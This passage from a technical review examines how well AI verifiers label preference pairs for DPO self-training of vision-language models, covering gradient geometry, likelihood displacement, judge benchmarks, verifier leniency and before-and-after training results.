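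The reversal rate should arguably be counted only among pairs that contrast a right answer with a wrong one. In the second case, the chosen answer was correct in 35% of pairs. If the rejected answer was wrong in all of those, reversals made up 30% of the contrasting pairs (15.1 out of 50.1), and 40% of the signal would remain. The update would be much weaker but would still favour correct answers on average. For cancellation alone to reverse the update, more than half of the pairs with a correct chosen answer would need a correct rejected answer too, which seems unlikely when the learner so often had no correct candidate at all.

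The remaining half of the pairs had two wrong answers. The update from a pair such as B over D (25 over 70, when the truth is 30) is not the negative of any correct update, and its effect depends on why the verifier preferred B. The model may learn something useful if the verifier preferred B because it at least subtracts, but it learns to write longer answers if the verifier preferred B for its length. A consistent preference of this kind makes the updates add up, and it presumably also causes some of the reversals. The independence assumption therefore probably fails both for the reversed pairs and for the pairs with two wrong answers.

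### Fidelity, transferability and a safe angle

Lin's analysis separates two ways in which an update can go wrong, using three directions in the space of weights. The first, g_V, is the update that the verifier's pairs produce. The second, g_P∗, is the update that correctly labelled pairs would produce on the same self-training prompts. The third, g_Q∗, is the update that correct pairs would produce on held-out prompts. Two cosines connect them:

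F = cos(g_V, g_P∗) and T = cos(g_P∗, g_Q∗).

Gradient fidelity, F, is low if the verifier's labels distort the gradient. Gradient transferability, T, is low if even the gradient from correct labels on these prompts is of little use on other prompts. Developers care about cos(g_V, g_Q∗) rather than F or T alone, since a small step along g_V improves the held-out objective only if this cosine is positive.

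Knowing F and T gives a limit on how bad it can be. Let v, p and q be vectors of length 1 in the three directions. Split v into a part along p and a part at right angles to it, and do the same with q:

v = Fp + √(1 − F²) a

q = Tp + √(1 − T²) b

Both a and b have length 1 and are perpendicular to p. Multiplying out, the terms that mix p with a or b vanish, which leaves

cos(g_V, g_Q∗) = FT + √(1 − F²)√(1 − T²) cos(a, b).

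The last cosine can't be below −1, so

cos(g_V, g_Q∗) ≥ FT − √(1 − F²)√(1 − T²).

The geometry is easier to remember. If the verifier's direction is 20° off the correct one, and the correct one is 30° off the held-out one, the verifier's direction is at most 50° off the held-out one. The worst case arises when both deviations lie in the same plane and go opposite ways from p. As long as the two angles add up to less than 90°, the step must help at least a little:

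arccos F + arccos T < 90°.

The Safe-Transfer Margin is Lin's name for the number of degrees to spare. When F and T are both positive, the condition is equivalent to F² + T² > 1.

Lin measured all the quantities at the start of training for one setup on MathVista and one on MMMU.

| | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| Learner and verifier | 4 billion parameters, Gemini-3.1-Pro | 8 billion parameters, Gemini-2.5-Pro |
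| F, and its angle | 0.76 (40.5°) | 0.38 (67.7°) |
| T, and its angle | 0.78 (38.7°) | 0.31 (71.9°) |
| Safe-Transfer Margin | +10.7° | −49.6° |
| Values of cos(g_V, g_Q∗) that F and T allow | 0.19 to 1.00 | −0.76 to 1.00 |
| Measured cos(g_V, g_Q∗) | 0.61 | −0.13 |

On MathVista the condition holds, and the measured cosine is well above the guaranteed minimum of 0.19. On MMMU the margin is far below zero. This is inconclusive and doesn't predict failure, because F and T are consistent with almost anything from strong harm to perfect alignment. For example, when Lin used the same MMMU setup but kept only pairs whose chosen answer had a high score, the margin was still −30.6°, but the measured cosine was +0.22.

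The condition is also very hard to meet when T is low. With T at 0.31, F would have to exceed 0.95, so the guarantee might not apply even to an excellent verifier.

The exact formula, before cos(a, b) is replaced with its worst-case value, can also be used to estimate how the verifier's sideways errors relate to the sideways part of the held-out direction. If the two were unrelated, cos(a, b) would be about zero and the measured cosine would be close to FT. For MathVista, FT is 0.59 and the measured cosine is 0.61. For MMMU, FT is 0.12 but the measured cosine is −0.13, which implies a cos(a, b) of about −0.28. The verifier's errors on MMMU therefore diluted the signal and also partly opposed the direction that would have helped on new questions. That learner did lose accuracy on held-out questions after training.

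The two columns differ in learner and verifier as well as in task, so the table can't isolate the effect of the task. A third measurement does so, at least for F, by using the learner and verifier from the MathVista column on MMMU. Fidelity was only 0.29 on MMMU, against 0.76 on MathVista. The update pointed mostly along the correct direction on MathVista, but on MMMU its sideways part was more than three times as large as its useful part.

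A cosine of 0.3 is substantial in a space with millions of dimensions, where unrelated directions have cosines very close to zero. Rao and Rachuri found an average of −0.0001 between the gradients for answering questions and for generating images in the larger version of Janus-Pro. The average between consecutive question-answering batches, each a single pair, was only 0.04. But averaging gradients over many pairs removes noise and raises the cosine. If single gradients have equal length and a typical cosine of 0.04 with each other, averages over two separate sets of 200 pairs should have a cosine of about 0.89. With a typical cosine of 0.002, the figure would be 0.29. A low T may therefore mean that what the model learns from MMMU doesn't carry over, or only that a few hundred questions from 30 subjects are too few to reveal a common direction, in which case more prompts would help.

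Computing F or T requires correct answers, which the loop is meant to do without. A developer with a few hundred labelled questions could estimate both, but could also just measure accuracy on those questions. F and T are more useful for finding the cause of a failure, since a low F calls for a better verifier and a low T calls for different prompts.

Both also describe only a very small first step. Over a full run, the gradients change and the curvature of the loss begins to matter. For the larger learners, Lin used Adafactor, which rescales the gradient before applying it, so the weights don't move exactly along g_V. When the held-out objective improves, the learner is better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which usually but not necessarily means it produces more right answers when it writes freely.

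### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

DPO can reduce the loss even when the chosen answer becomes less likely, because Δ depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose the probability of the chosen answer, A, falls from 0.20 to 0.10, while that of the rejected answer, D, falls from 0.10 to 0.01. A's probability has halved and D's has fallen to a tenth, so Δ is log 5, or 1.6, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.616. The 0.19 of probability that the two answers have lost goes to other texts, about which the pair contains no information.

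Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss falls, but the average log-probability of the chosen answers ends up lower than before training. They call it benign when the probability moves to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiment used one prompt and single-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, mostly in favour of harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

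A toy example shows how this can happen. A model places words on a single scale of negativity, with "Never" at 1.5, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −1, and scores each word by multiplying its position by a number h. To favour "No" over "Never", DPO has to lower h, since "Never" is the more negative of the two. Lowering h by 1 takes 1.5 off the score of "Never" and 1 off the score of "No", so "No" gains 0.5 relative to "Never", but it also adds 1 to the score of "Yes". Real models use thousands of dimensions, but Razin and colleagues show that the same thing happens in them. The update follows the difference between the two words' vectors, and if the words are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share.

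For longer answers, the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity) measures how similar the two answers in a pair are, using the model's internal vectors. It sums the vectors for each answer, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO on pairs meant to teach refusal, displacement reduced the share of unsafe requests it refused from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented this drop.

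Similar pairs are a concern for the loop because its candidates all come from one model answering one question. A and B differ in little more than the reading of one bar and the resulting sum. Pairing the best candidate with the worst should help somewhat, since A and D have less in common. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups attribute the effect to similar pairs, though they measure similarity in different ways. It also cites repeated findings that DPO weakens mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct, so displaced probability is likely to land on a wrong one. The effect extends to test data, where *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected answers dropped sharply.

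The derivation's penalty for moving away from the reference model protects less than one would expect. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss also follows from a second objective, whose penalty covers only the answers that appear in the pairs. Under this objective, each answer in a pair incurs a penalty proportional to t log t, where t is its new probability divided by its old one. The penalty is smallest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, rather than at t = 1, where the probability is unchanged. If some answer outside the pair has a reward at least as high, the best solution cuts both answers to 37% of their original probability or less.

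Pipano and colleagues consider that condition mild, because a pair leaves out nearly every possible text. For the bicycle chart, another wording of "30 more" would satisfy it, and the displacement would then be harmless. Their result shows that the loss allows both probabilities to fall, not that both will fall in every training run. They propose replacing t log t with (log t)²/2, which is smallest at t = 1.

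Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained InternVL3 vision-language models on about 320,000 pairs and described a "collapse" in the likelihood of chosen answers in *ACPO*, but the effect they measured was milder. The implicit reward of the chosen answers (the log-ratio to the reference model, times β) rose at first, declined after about 1,000 steps and ended near +2, while that of the rejected answers reached −25. Because the chosen answers' final reward was positive, they were still likelier than before training, so this run doesn't meet Razin and colleagues' definition of likelihood displacement. Most of the separation came from making the rejected answers less likely.

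DPO lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the picture, from 88.48 to 86.89. The 8-billion-parameter model lost about as much. Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to weaker grounding in the image. Their modified method, which pushes the rejected answer down less once the gap between it and the preferred answer is wide enough, raised the larger model's score to 89.22. Plain DPO did raise the larger model's instruction-following score, from 0.480 to 0.500.

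A common remedy adds a second term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the chosen answer. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), such a term largely suppressed the decline, although the experiments didn't include a run without the term. The same paper cites a comparison in which none of 20 variants of DPO reliably beat the original. The extra term helps the loop if the chosen answer is right, but in Lin's MMMU setup, where 35% of the chosen responses were correct, it would train the learner to write wrong answers in about two pairs out of three.

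### Lowering the loss without the image

For a vision-language model, the prompt x consists of an image and a question, and every probability in the loss depends on both. But the learner can reduce the loss without using the image to tell the two answers apart if preferred and rejected answers differ consistently in length or tone.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, tested whether models learn from the images during DPO. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. On MMHalBench, a benchmark on which GPT-4 grades answers for quality and hallucination, the version trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better. This suggests that the model learned from the text rather than the images.

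This result comes from one small model and one dataset, whose answers came from 12 models. Answers from different models differ a lot in style, which makes text-only shortcuts easy to find. In the loop, all candidates come from the same learner, so their style should vary less. Some differences will remain, and a verifier that scores certain phrasing higher will select for them. Rao and Rachuri saw something similar when they trained Janus-Pro on pairs of its own answers. Its score for describing images rose by 0.26 on a scale of 0 to 6, but they traced 42% of the gain to longer answers.

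*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the gradient. It divides the weights into those that mainly process the image and those that mainly process language. For the first group, the update is again a difference between two gradients, one for each answer. If both answers draw on the same visual evidence, the two gradients are similar and largely cancel, so training mostly changes the language weights. The paper presents parts of this argument as heuristic, and whether the argument applies depends on what the answers disagree about. A and C read the bars equally well but differ over which months to compare, so the model can learn little about vision from that pair. A and B differ over whether the March bar stands at 70 or 65, which can be determined only from the image, so that pair should provide a useful signal to the visual weights, provided that the verifier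 reads the bar correctly.

One remedy is to change the image and leave the text alone. Wang and colleagues add a second loss in which the same answer y⁺ appears with the original image m⁺ and with a randomly cropped version m⁻ that contains less information:

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺|m⁺, x)/π_ref(y⁺|m⁺, x)) − β log(π(y⁺|m⁻, x)/π_ref(y⁺|m⁻, x))),

where x now stands for the question alone. Since question and answer are the same on both sides, a general liking for certain texts can't lower this loss. A third term keeps the chosen answer from becoming less likely, which addresses displacement as well. Bunny's score on MMHalBench was 2.11 before training, 2.28 after ordinary DPO and 2.96 with the full method. For a second model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, ordinary DPO lowered the score from 2.19 to 2.14, while the full method raised it to 2.39. Part of Bunny's improvement may come from saying less, because on another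 benchmark its descriptions covered 67% of the objects in the picture, down from 76%.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, use altered images alone in their method, Image-DPO. The learner writes questions and answers about images, many of them generated, and the method blurs, pixelates or edits each image to make the rejected version. To show how strongly models rely on expectation, they first built a benchmark that pairs questions suggesting an obvious answer with images that contradict it, such as a ring-shaped football. People got about 98% right and GPT-4o 66%. Training with Image-DPO improved the open models they tried.

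Corrupted images introduce their own shortcut, because the model can lower the loss by becoming less confident when a picture is blurred, without reading sharp pictures any better. Edits that change the content, such as redrawing the March bar at 65, make this harder. The method also assumes that the answer is right for the original image. If the verifier has chosen B, the extra loss will link the answer 25 more strongly to a chart that shows 30.

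## Tests of verifiers on their own

Whether a DPO update helps depends largely on how well the verifier's scores track correctness, which researchers can measure without training anything. They give the verifier answers of known quality and count how often it judges them correctly. In some tests it picks the better of two answers, and in others it decides whether a single answer is right. Neither kind of test exactly matches the self-improvement loop, which uses the verifier's scores to pick the best and worst of four answers from one learner.

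### Benchmarks for judges

*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) describes Meta's Multimodal RewardBench 2 as the current standard. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) built it from 1,000 pairs of responses for each of four tasks: generating images, editing images, writing text interleaved with images, and reasoning about images. A judge receives every pair in both orders and earns a point each time it picks the response that people preferred.

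For the first three tasks, nine models first compared the responses, and the researchers dropped any pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three annotators then rated each remaining pair, and about half of the pairs passed a filter for clear preferences. The reasoning questions have known answers. In those pairs, the better response has the right answer and reasoning in which none of the three annotators found a major error, while the worse one has a wrong answer or badly flawed reasoning.

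| Judge (agreement with people, %) | Text to image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4 | 61.7 | 61.5 | 54.6 | 59.3 |

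Guessing would score 50%, and people score above 90%. For the three generation tasks, the filters exaggerate the gap between judges and people, because one removes pairs that judges find easy and the other removes pairs that people find hard. The reasoning pairs didn't go through the first filter, yet reasoning is the weakest task for nearly every judge except Gemini 3 Pro.

The pairs most similar to those in the self-improvement loop each contain one correct and one incorrect response, both text-only. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the annotators on 82% of these pairs, GPT-5 on 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 66% and Qwen3-VL-8B on 54%. A small open model may therefore judge hard visual reasoning only slightly better than chance. Questions with a single image are easier, and Qwen3-VL-32B reached 70% on text-only responses to them.

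The loop also compares only answers from the same model. On the generation tasks, the best judges were roughly 5 to 13 points less accurate on same-model pairs than on pairs from two different models. This gap mostly disappeared on reasoning tasks, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate on same-model pairs (70.5% against 65.4%). This may be because two images from one generator can differ only in detail, while two numerical answers such as 30 and 25 are clearly different even when the same model produced both.

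Specialised verifiers did poorly. CLIPScore, which measures image-text similarity, got 51% on text-to-image pairs. UnifiedReward, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on human preferences, got 55.1% on single-image reasoning, compared with 53.7% for the original model.

Still, judges that score higher on the benchmark tend to be better at picking the best of several responses. Hu and colleagues had seven judges pick the best of eight responses, and the quality of the picks correlated with the judges' benchmark scores at above 0.8 for every task. When GPT-5 picked among GPT-4o's responses, GPT-4o's accuracy on EMMA, a set of multimodal reasoning problems, rose from 32% to 45%. This is good evidence about how well judges select the chosen response in a preference pair, but it doesn't test how well they select the rejected one.

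Scores on the image tasks have moved little since. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 75.1% on image generation and 77.4% on editing, or 78.9% and 79.2% with the paper's generated grading criteria. Some of the shortfall on such benchmarks may come from errors in the benchmarks themselves. *RubricRM* (2026) reports mismatched images and wrong preference labels in GenAI-Bench, an older set of about 1,700 comparisons. Limiting the test to items that three experts unanimously confirmed raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 73.9% to 84.8%, no doubt partly because it also removed the closest comparisons.

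### What the older benchmarks add

The first *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) has 5,211 pairs in six areas. The best judges at the time reached 72%, and most did poorly on reasoning and safety. VL-RewardBench, another early benchmark, has 1,247 pairs. Its builders kept only items that several small models got wrong (*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, 2026).

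That selection can push a judge's score below 50%. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini scores 41.5% overall and 34.5% on the hallucination items. The trained reward models Skywork-VL Reward and IXC-2.5-Reward score higher, at 73% and 66%, but both get only about 60% on reasoning. The weakness in reasoning therefore appears on three benchmarks that were built differently.

A verifier's benchmark score can also depend on how it is prompted and how its answers are scored. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* reports an attempt to run VL-RewardBench by scoring each answer separately and taking the higher score as the preference, much as the loop does. GPT-4o scored 80%, compared with a published 65%, and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision scored 77%, compared with about 38%. The paper warns against comparing these figures with the leaderboard, but a change of protocol that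 roughly doubles a judge's score is reason enough for a developer to test a verifier with the exact prompt and scoring method that the loop will use.

### The tendency to approve

Pairwise benchmarks force a choice and so can't show whether a judge is too lenient. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) measured leniency directly in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. They had models from more than 13 families judge about 1,300 complete attempts at tasks on simulated websites (VisualWebArena) and desktop computers (OSWorld). The agents had succeeded in 47% of the web tasks and 22% of the desktop tasks. Each verifier received the screenshots and actions and answered "success", "partial success" or "failure", with partial success counting as failure. The researchers compared these answers with the results of the benchmarks' own checking scripts, after repairing faults in VisualWebArena's.

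Most verifiers recognised around 90% of the successes, but they caught only 34% to 78% of the failures. Andrade and colleagues call this agreement bias. In one example, an agent had to buy the cheapest product with a certain attribute. It searched, put the first result in the basket and stopped. The verifier approved, although the agent had neither sorted by price nor checked out.

| Verifier | Successes recognised | Failures caught | Successes recognised, two steps | Failures caught, two steps |
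|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 34% | 90% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% | 92% | 65% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 51% | 89% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 86% | 78% | 85% | 87% |

Wrongly approved failures do the most damage where the agent usually fails. On OSWorld, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified 97% of the successes and 63% of the failures, an accuracy of about 71%. But because 78% of all attempts were failures, about 58% of the attempts it approved had failed.

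The usual fixes did little to reduce the bias. It persisted across 28 prompt templates, including some with shuffled criteria and reworded labels, and a plain yes-or-no scale made it worse. A majority vote over eight verdicts barely changed the results. On failed web attempts, a single sampled verdict was right only 48% of the time, and voting can't help when the most common verdict is wrong. Extended reasoning helped more, raising the share of failures caught from 47% to 55% on the web tasks and from 63% to 73% on the desktop tasks.

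In their remedy, the verifier first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what success should look like. It then judges the full attempt against that description. The steps are separate because, when one prompt asks for both, the description tends to shift towards whatever the agent did. The method improved failure detection in every model, by up to 25 points, but reduced recognition of successes by up to 6 points. Some of the missed successes were attempts like the careless purchase above, which a lenient script had passed.

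The two-step verifier, which gave better verdicts, also gave more useful feedback. On the web tasks, an agent completed 45% alone, 46% with advice from the ordinary verifier and 54% with advice from the two-step verifier. When a robot had to hang a tool on a stand, it fully succeeded in 24% of attempts without a verifier, 16% with the ordinary verifier's interventions and 32% with the two-step verifier's. The robot results come from 50 attempts per condition, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain. None of these tests changed the agents' weights.

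On the bicycle chart, a first step might produce "read the January and March bars, then subtract". That should expose C and D, which used the wrong method, but it wouldn't expose B, which applied the right method to a misread bar. Andrade and colleagues similarly trace many of the remaining failures to weak visual perception.

Leniency does no harm in a loop that ranks answers if it raises every candidate's score equally. But a lenient verifier may give several candidates the maximum score, which creates ties. If the chosen answer must pass a threshold, more wrong answers will pass.

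### When the answer comes with an explanation

The loop's candidates usually include reasoning, which can itself make a verifier more likely to approve an answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges the same answers with and without explanations. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The judges rejected 42% of the wrong answers without an explanation, 30% with a plain justification and 29% with the generating model's own step-by-step reasoning. Deliberately persuasive arguments misled the judges no more than plain justifications did.

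The judges also accepted more right answers when they saw reasoning, wrongly rejecting about 12% of them, compared with 23% without explanations. Overall accuracy therefore fell by less than two points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed most of the change. In signal detection theory terms, the judges' criterion for saying "correct" shifted, but their ability to tell right from wrong showed no clear change on average.

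That is fairly reassuring for ranking if all four explanations are equally plausible, but they won't always be. When Cai and colleagues merged answer and explanation into one text, as the loop does, the explanation raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. If candidate B explains its misreading fluently and candidate A gives only the number 30, an increase of that size could determine which one is preferred.

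Persuasive explanations can mislead judges even on questions they can answer correctly. On a separate set of easy questions, the judges answered 93% correctly themselves, but these explanations cut their rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to be conservative, or to solve the question first, helped on average. The conservative instruction's effect on the rejection rate ranged from a 23-point gain for one model to a one-point loss for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Lin used as a verifier, was one of two judges whose rejection rate didn't fall with explanations, though it still accepted roughly a third of the wrong answers.

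### Which errors a verifier catches

A verifier's accuracy also depends on the questions and on which model wrote the answers. *Variation in Verification* (2025), a study of language models, separates the ability to recognise right answers from the ability to spot wrong ones, which an average combines. As problems get easier, verifiers recognise more of the right answers, but their success at spotting wrong ones does not change predictably. Whether they catch an error depends mainly on the model that made it, and stronger models' errors are harder to catch.

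More capable verifiers generally perform better, but the relationship is roughly linear only for problems of medium difficulty. A stronger verifier may therefore help less on very easy or very hard questions. Developers who move to a stronger learner also need to retest the verifier, even if it performed well on the previous learner's answers.

In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) varied the kind of error that verifiers had to detect. In one test, a video showed an object hidden under one of three shuffled cups, and the verifier had to tell a true account of the object's path from a false one. Some false accounts began under the wrong cup, which the opening frames disproved. Others began and ended correctly but were wrong in between. In the six combinations of model and task that passed the researchers' checks, verifiers scored the true account higher 85% to 96%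 of the time against the first kind of error, but only 46% to 58% of the time against the second.

The same problem affects the choice of verifier. Weng and Huang paired true statements about 400 natural videos with two kinds of false ones: denials that an event happened, and statements that kept the event but changed a detail. Most errors in the answers a verifier judges are errors of detail. Choosing the verifier by its accuracy on denials lowered accuracy on changed details by 8.9 points, and the chosen verifier recovered about half as much accuracy when it picked among a model's answers.

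Letting the verifier reason in writing before its verdict gave mixed results. In the cup test and a similar one with switches, Weng and Huang used pairs of videos with the same two accounts, where the account that was true of one video was false of the other. For three of four models, reasoning raised the share of pairs with both videos judged correctly from 5–9% to 70–100%. On natural videos, where the verifier first had to find the relevant event, reasoning did not help significantly, and two models lost about 23 points against denials. Reasoning seems to help a verifier combine facts it already has, so it would help more with catching faulty subtraction on the bicycle chart than with catching a misread bar.

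*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that all five vision-language models it compared accepted wrong answers more often on medical images than on general ones.

### Rubric accuracy on three benchmarks

Lin's June 2026 paper tested four Qwen models as verifiers of the kind the loop uses. The models judged answers with the yes-or-no rubric, and their accuracy was 0.64 to 0.72 on BLINK, 0.35 to 0.66 on MathVista and 0.08 to 0.23 on MMMU.

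Lin defines accuracy as the share of cases in which the verifier's verdict matches that of the benchmark's official scorer. A verifier that guessed by coin toss would score about 0.5, however many of the answers were right. The 0.35 on MathVista is below that, and the 0.08 is far below it. Reversing every verdict behind the 0.08 score would raise it to 0.92.

Before training, the 2-billion-parameter learner answered 17.9% of MMMU questions correctly. If the answers the verifiers judged were correct at about that rate, a verifier that rejected everything would score 0.82 and one that approved everything would score 0.18. The observed scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.23, around the second figure, which is consistent with strong agreement bias.

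However, a tendency to approve answers can't by itself explain a score of 0.08. At a success rate of 17.9%, a verifier with this score must accept at least 90% of the wrong answers and also reject at least 55% of the right ones. Few verifiers would do that by misunderstanding the questions, and a fault in the measurement seems at least as likely. The evaluation program may have counted unreadable verdicts as disagreements. The official scorer may also have rejected correct answers in the wrong format, in which case a verifier that accepted them would count as mistaken. Strict scoring would also help explain why the success rate is below what guessing should achieve, since most MMMU questions are multiple choice, usually with four options.

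The distinction matters for the loop that Lin later ran with these verifiers. Suppose a verifier scores right answers 0.9 and wrong ones 0.8, and the program counts any score above 0.5 as a "yes". Its verdicts on MMMU would match the scorer only 18% of the time, but it would rank every pair correctly. A verifier with inverted judgement would rank most pairs backwards. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, so the table is better evidence that reliability varies between tasks than of how harmful the MMMU pairs would be.

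### The ceiling set by the candidates

A direct test of a verifier's usefulness in the loop measures how often the candidate it scores highest is correct. In the September paper, Lin reports this rate for three learners and two verifiers on MMMU. Even a perfect verifier can't exceed pass@4, the share of questions for which at least one of four candidates is correct. Selection efficiency is the verifier's rate divided by pass@4.

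| Learner | Verifier | pass@4 | Chosen-response precision | Selection efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

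For 42 of every 100 prompts in the first row, all four candidates are wrong, so no verifier could choose a correct one. Gemini-3.1-Pro picks a correct answer for 41 and passes over a correct candidate for the other 17. A perfect verifier would therefore raise precision by at most 17 points, to 58%. Sampling more candidates or using easier questions would raise that limit.

Preference reversals made up 12% of this setup's pairs, so in about 12 of the 17 cases where the verifier missed a correct candidate, it also ranked one last. If each of these prompts had only one correct candidate, a random order of the three unchosen answers would put it last only a third of the time. Either many of these prompts had several correct candidates, or the verifier tended to score correct candidates below incorrect ones.

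Efficiency also needs to be compared with that of a random pick, which is 0.75 where three of the four candidates are correct and 0.25 where only one is. This may partly explain why both verifiers look best with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the learner with the highest pass@4. This learner is also an older model and had the lowest held-out accuracy of the three before training, so its errors may have been easier to catch, as *Variation in Verification* would predict. Whatever the reason, no single number describes Gemini-3.1-Pro as a verifier, because its efficiency ranges from 0.64 to 0.89 on one benchmark.

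### From average accuracy to the top-scored answer

A verifier's average accuracy can hide a consistent bias. GPT-5 scored 70% on the reasoning pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2, but where one response contained images and the other only text, its choice matched the annotators' 88% of the time when they preferred the response with images and 39% when they preferred the text-only one. This bias wouldn't matter in the self-improvement loop, where the candidates are normally all text, but an average could also hide a preference for length or confidence, which would show up only if accuracy were split by those features.

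When only one of several candidates is right, a verifier also ranks it first less often than its pairwise accuracy might suggest. Suppose there are four candidates and the verifier's scores have independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance. If the verifier ranks the right answer above any given wrong one 75% of the time, about the level of the best judges described above, it ranks the right answer first only 54% of the time and last 7% of the time. With 90% pairwise accuracy, it would rank the right answer first 78% of the time.

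Some benchmarks have begun to test whole rankings. MM-RLHF-RewardBench, which has only 170 items, includes a measure that gives credit only when a judge orders every pair for a prompt correctly (*DT2IT-MRM*, 2026). *You Only Judge Once* (2026) goes further, introducing two benchmarks for images and video in which each item is a ranking of several responses. These are closer to the verifier's task in the training loop, but to be a good test, their responses must also resemble the learner's own, which change as it trains.

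## Training studies that compare a model before and after

Testing a verifier on its own involves no training, so it can't show whether the verifier's preference pairs improve a learner. To find out, most researchers run the self-improvement loop and score the learner before and after. Nearly all of them report gains, but these could have causes other than the verifier's good judgement. DPO might help a little regardless of the labels, the training data might have included the test questions, or the researchers might have published the best of many runs.

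| Study | Learner | Source of the labels | Training data | One main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2024 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP and the learner's own probabilities | About 13,000 prompts, the same in each of three rounds | CHAIR, sentence level: 48.8% to 21.0% |
| Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | LLaVA-1.5-13B | CLIP | 100,000 images, 10,000 pairs per trained model | Object HalBench: 51.6% to 9.4% |
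| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Janus-1.3B, an image generator | GPT-4o-mini | 553 prompts, 380 pairs | GenEval: 58.4% to 69.6% |
| *LoV3D*, 2026 | Qwen-2.5-14B with an encoder for brain scans | A program | 3,993 scans | Correct diagnoses: 93.3% to 93.7% |
| Yu and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | A general model with checklists | Training questions from three benchmarks, 32 candidates each | Average accuracy: 81.1% to 82.7% |
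| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | InternVL3-8B and two LLaVA models | Internal features | Answers from VLFeedback | Object HalBench, InternVL3: 27.0% to 21.0% |

CHAIR compares the objects a caption names with those in the image. Its sentence-level score is the share of whole captions, not sentences, that mention at least one absent object. Object HalBench reports the same kind of figure, so lower is better on both. GenEval tests whether generated images match short descriptions such as "a photo of a laptop and a carrot".

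The two studies from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, named an absent object in about half its captions, which left a lot of room for improvement. Two other methods of that period used vision-language models as judges. RLAIF-V had these models score answers and sorted the answers by number of hallucinations, while LLaVA-Critic trained an open model specifically to evaluate answers.

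General models with more detailed instructions now do much of the judging, as in the checklists of Yu and colleagues. Some developers have also replaced preference pairs with reinforcement learning. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) applied one such method, DAPO, to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and raised its accuracy on a hallucination test from 66.9% to 77.8%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, DAPO raised accuracy from 57.5% to 70.0%, and a version aimed at hallucinations that are hard to verify reached 72.8%.

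### What the CLIP score added

Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of 7.62% for the smaller LLaVA model across 12 scores, which they converted to a 100-point scale. More than half of that gain comes from the two CHAIR scores. The average of the other ten rose from 66.3 to 69.2, and some barely changed. MME perception, which tests basic recognition, rose from 1510.7 to 1524.2, and accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, rose from 62.0% to 62.3%.

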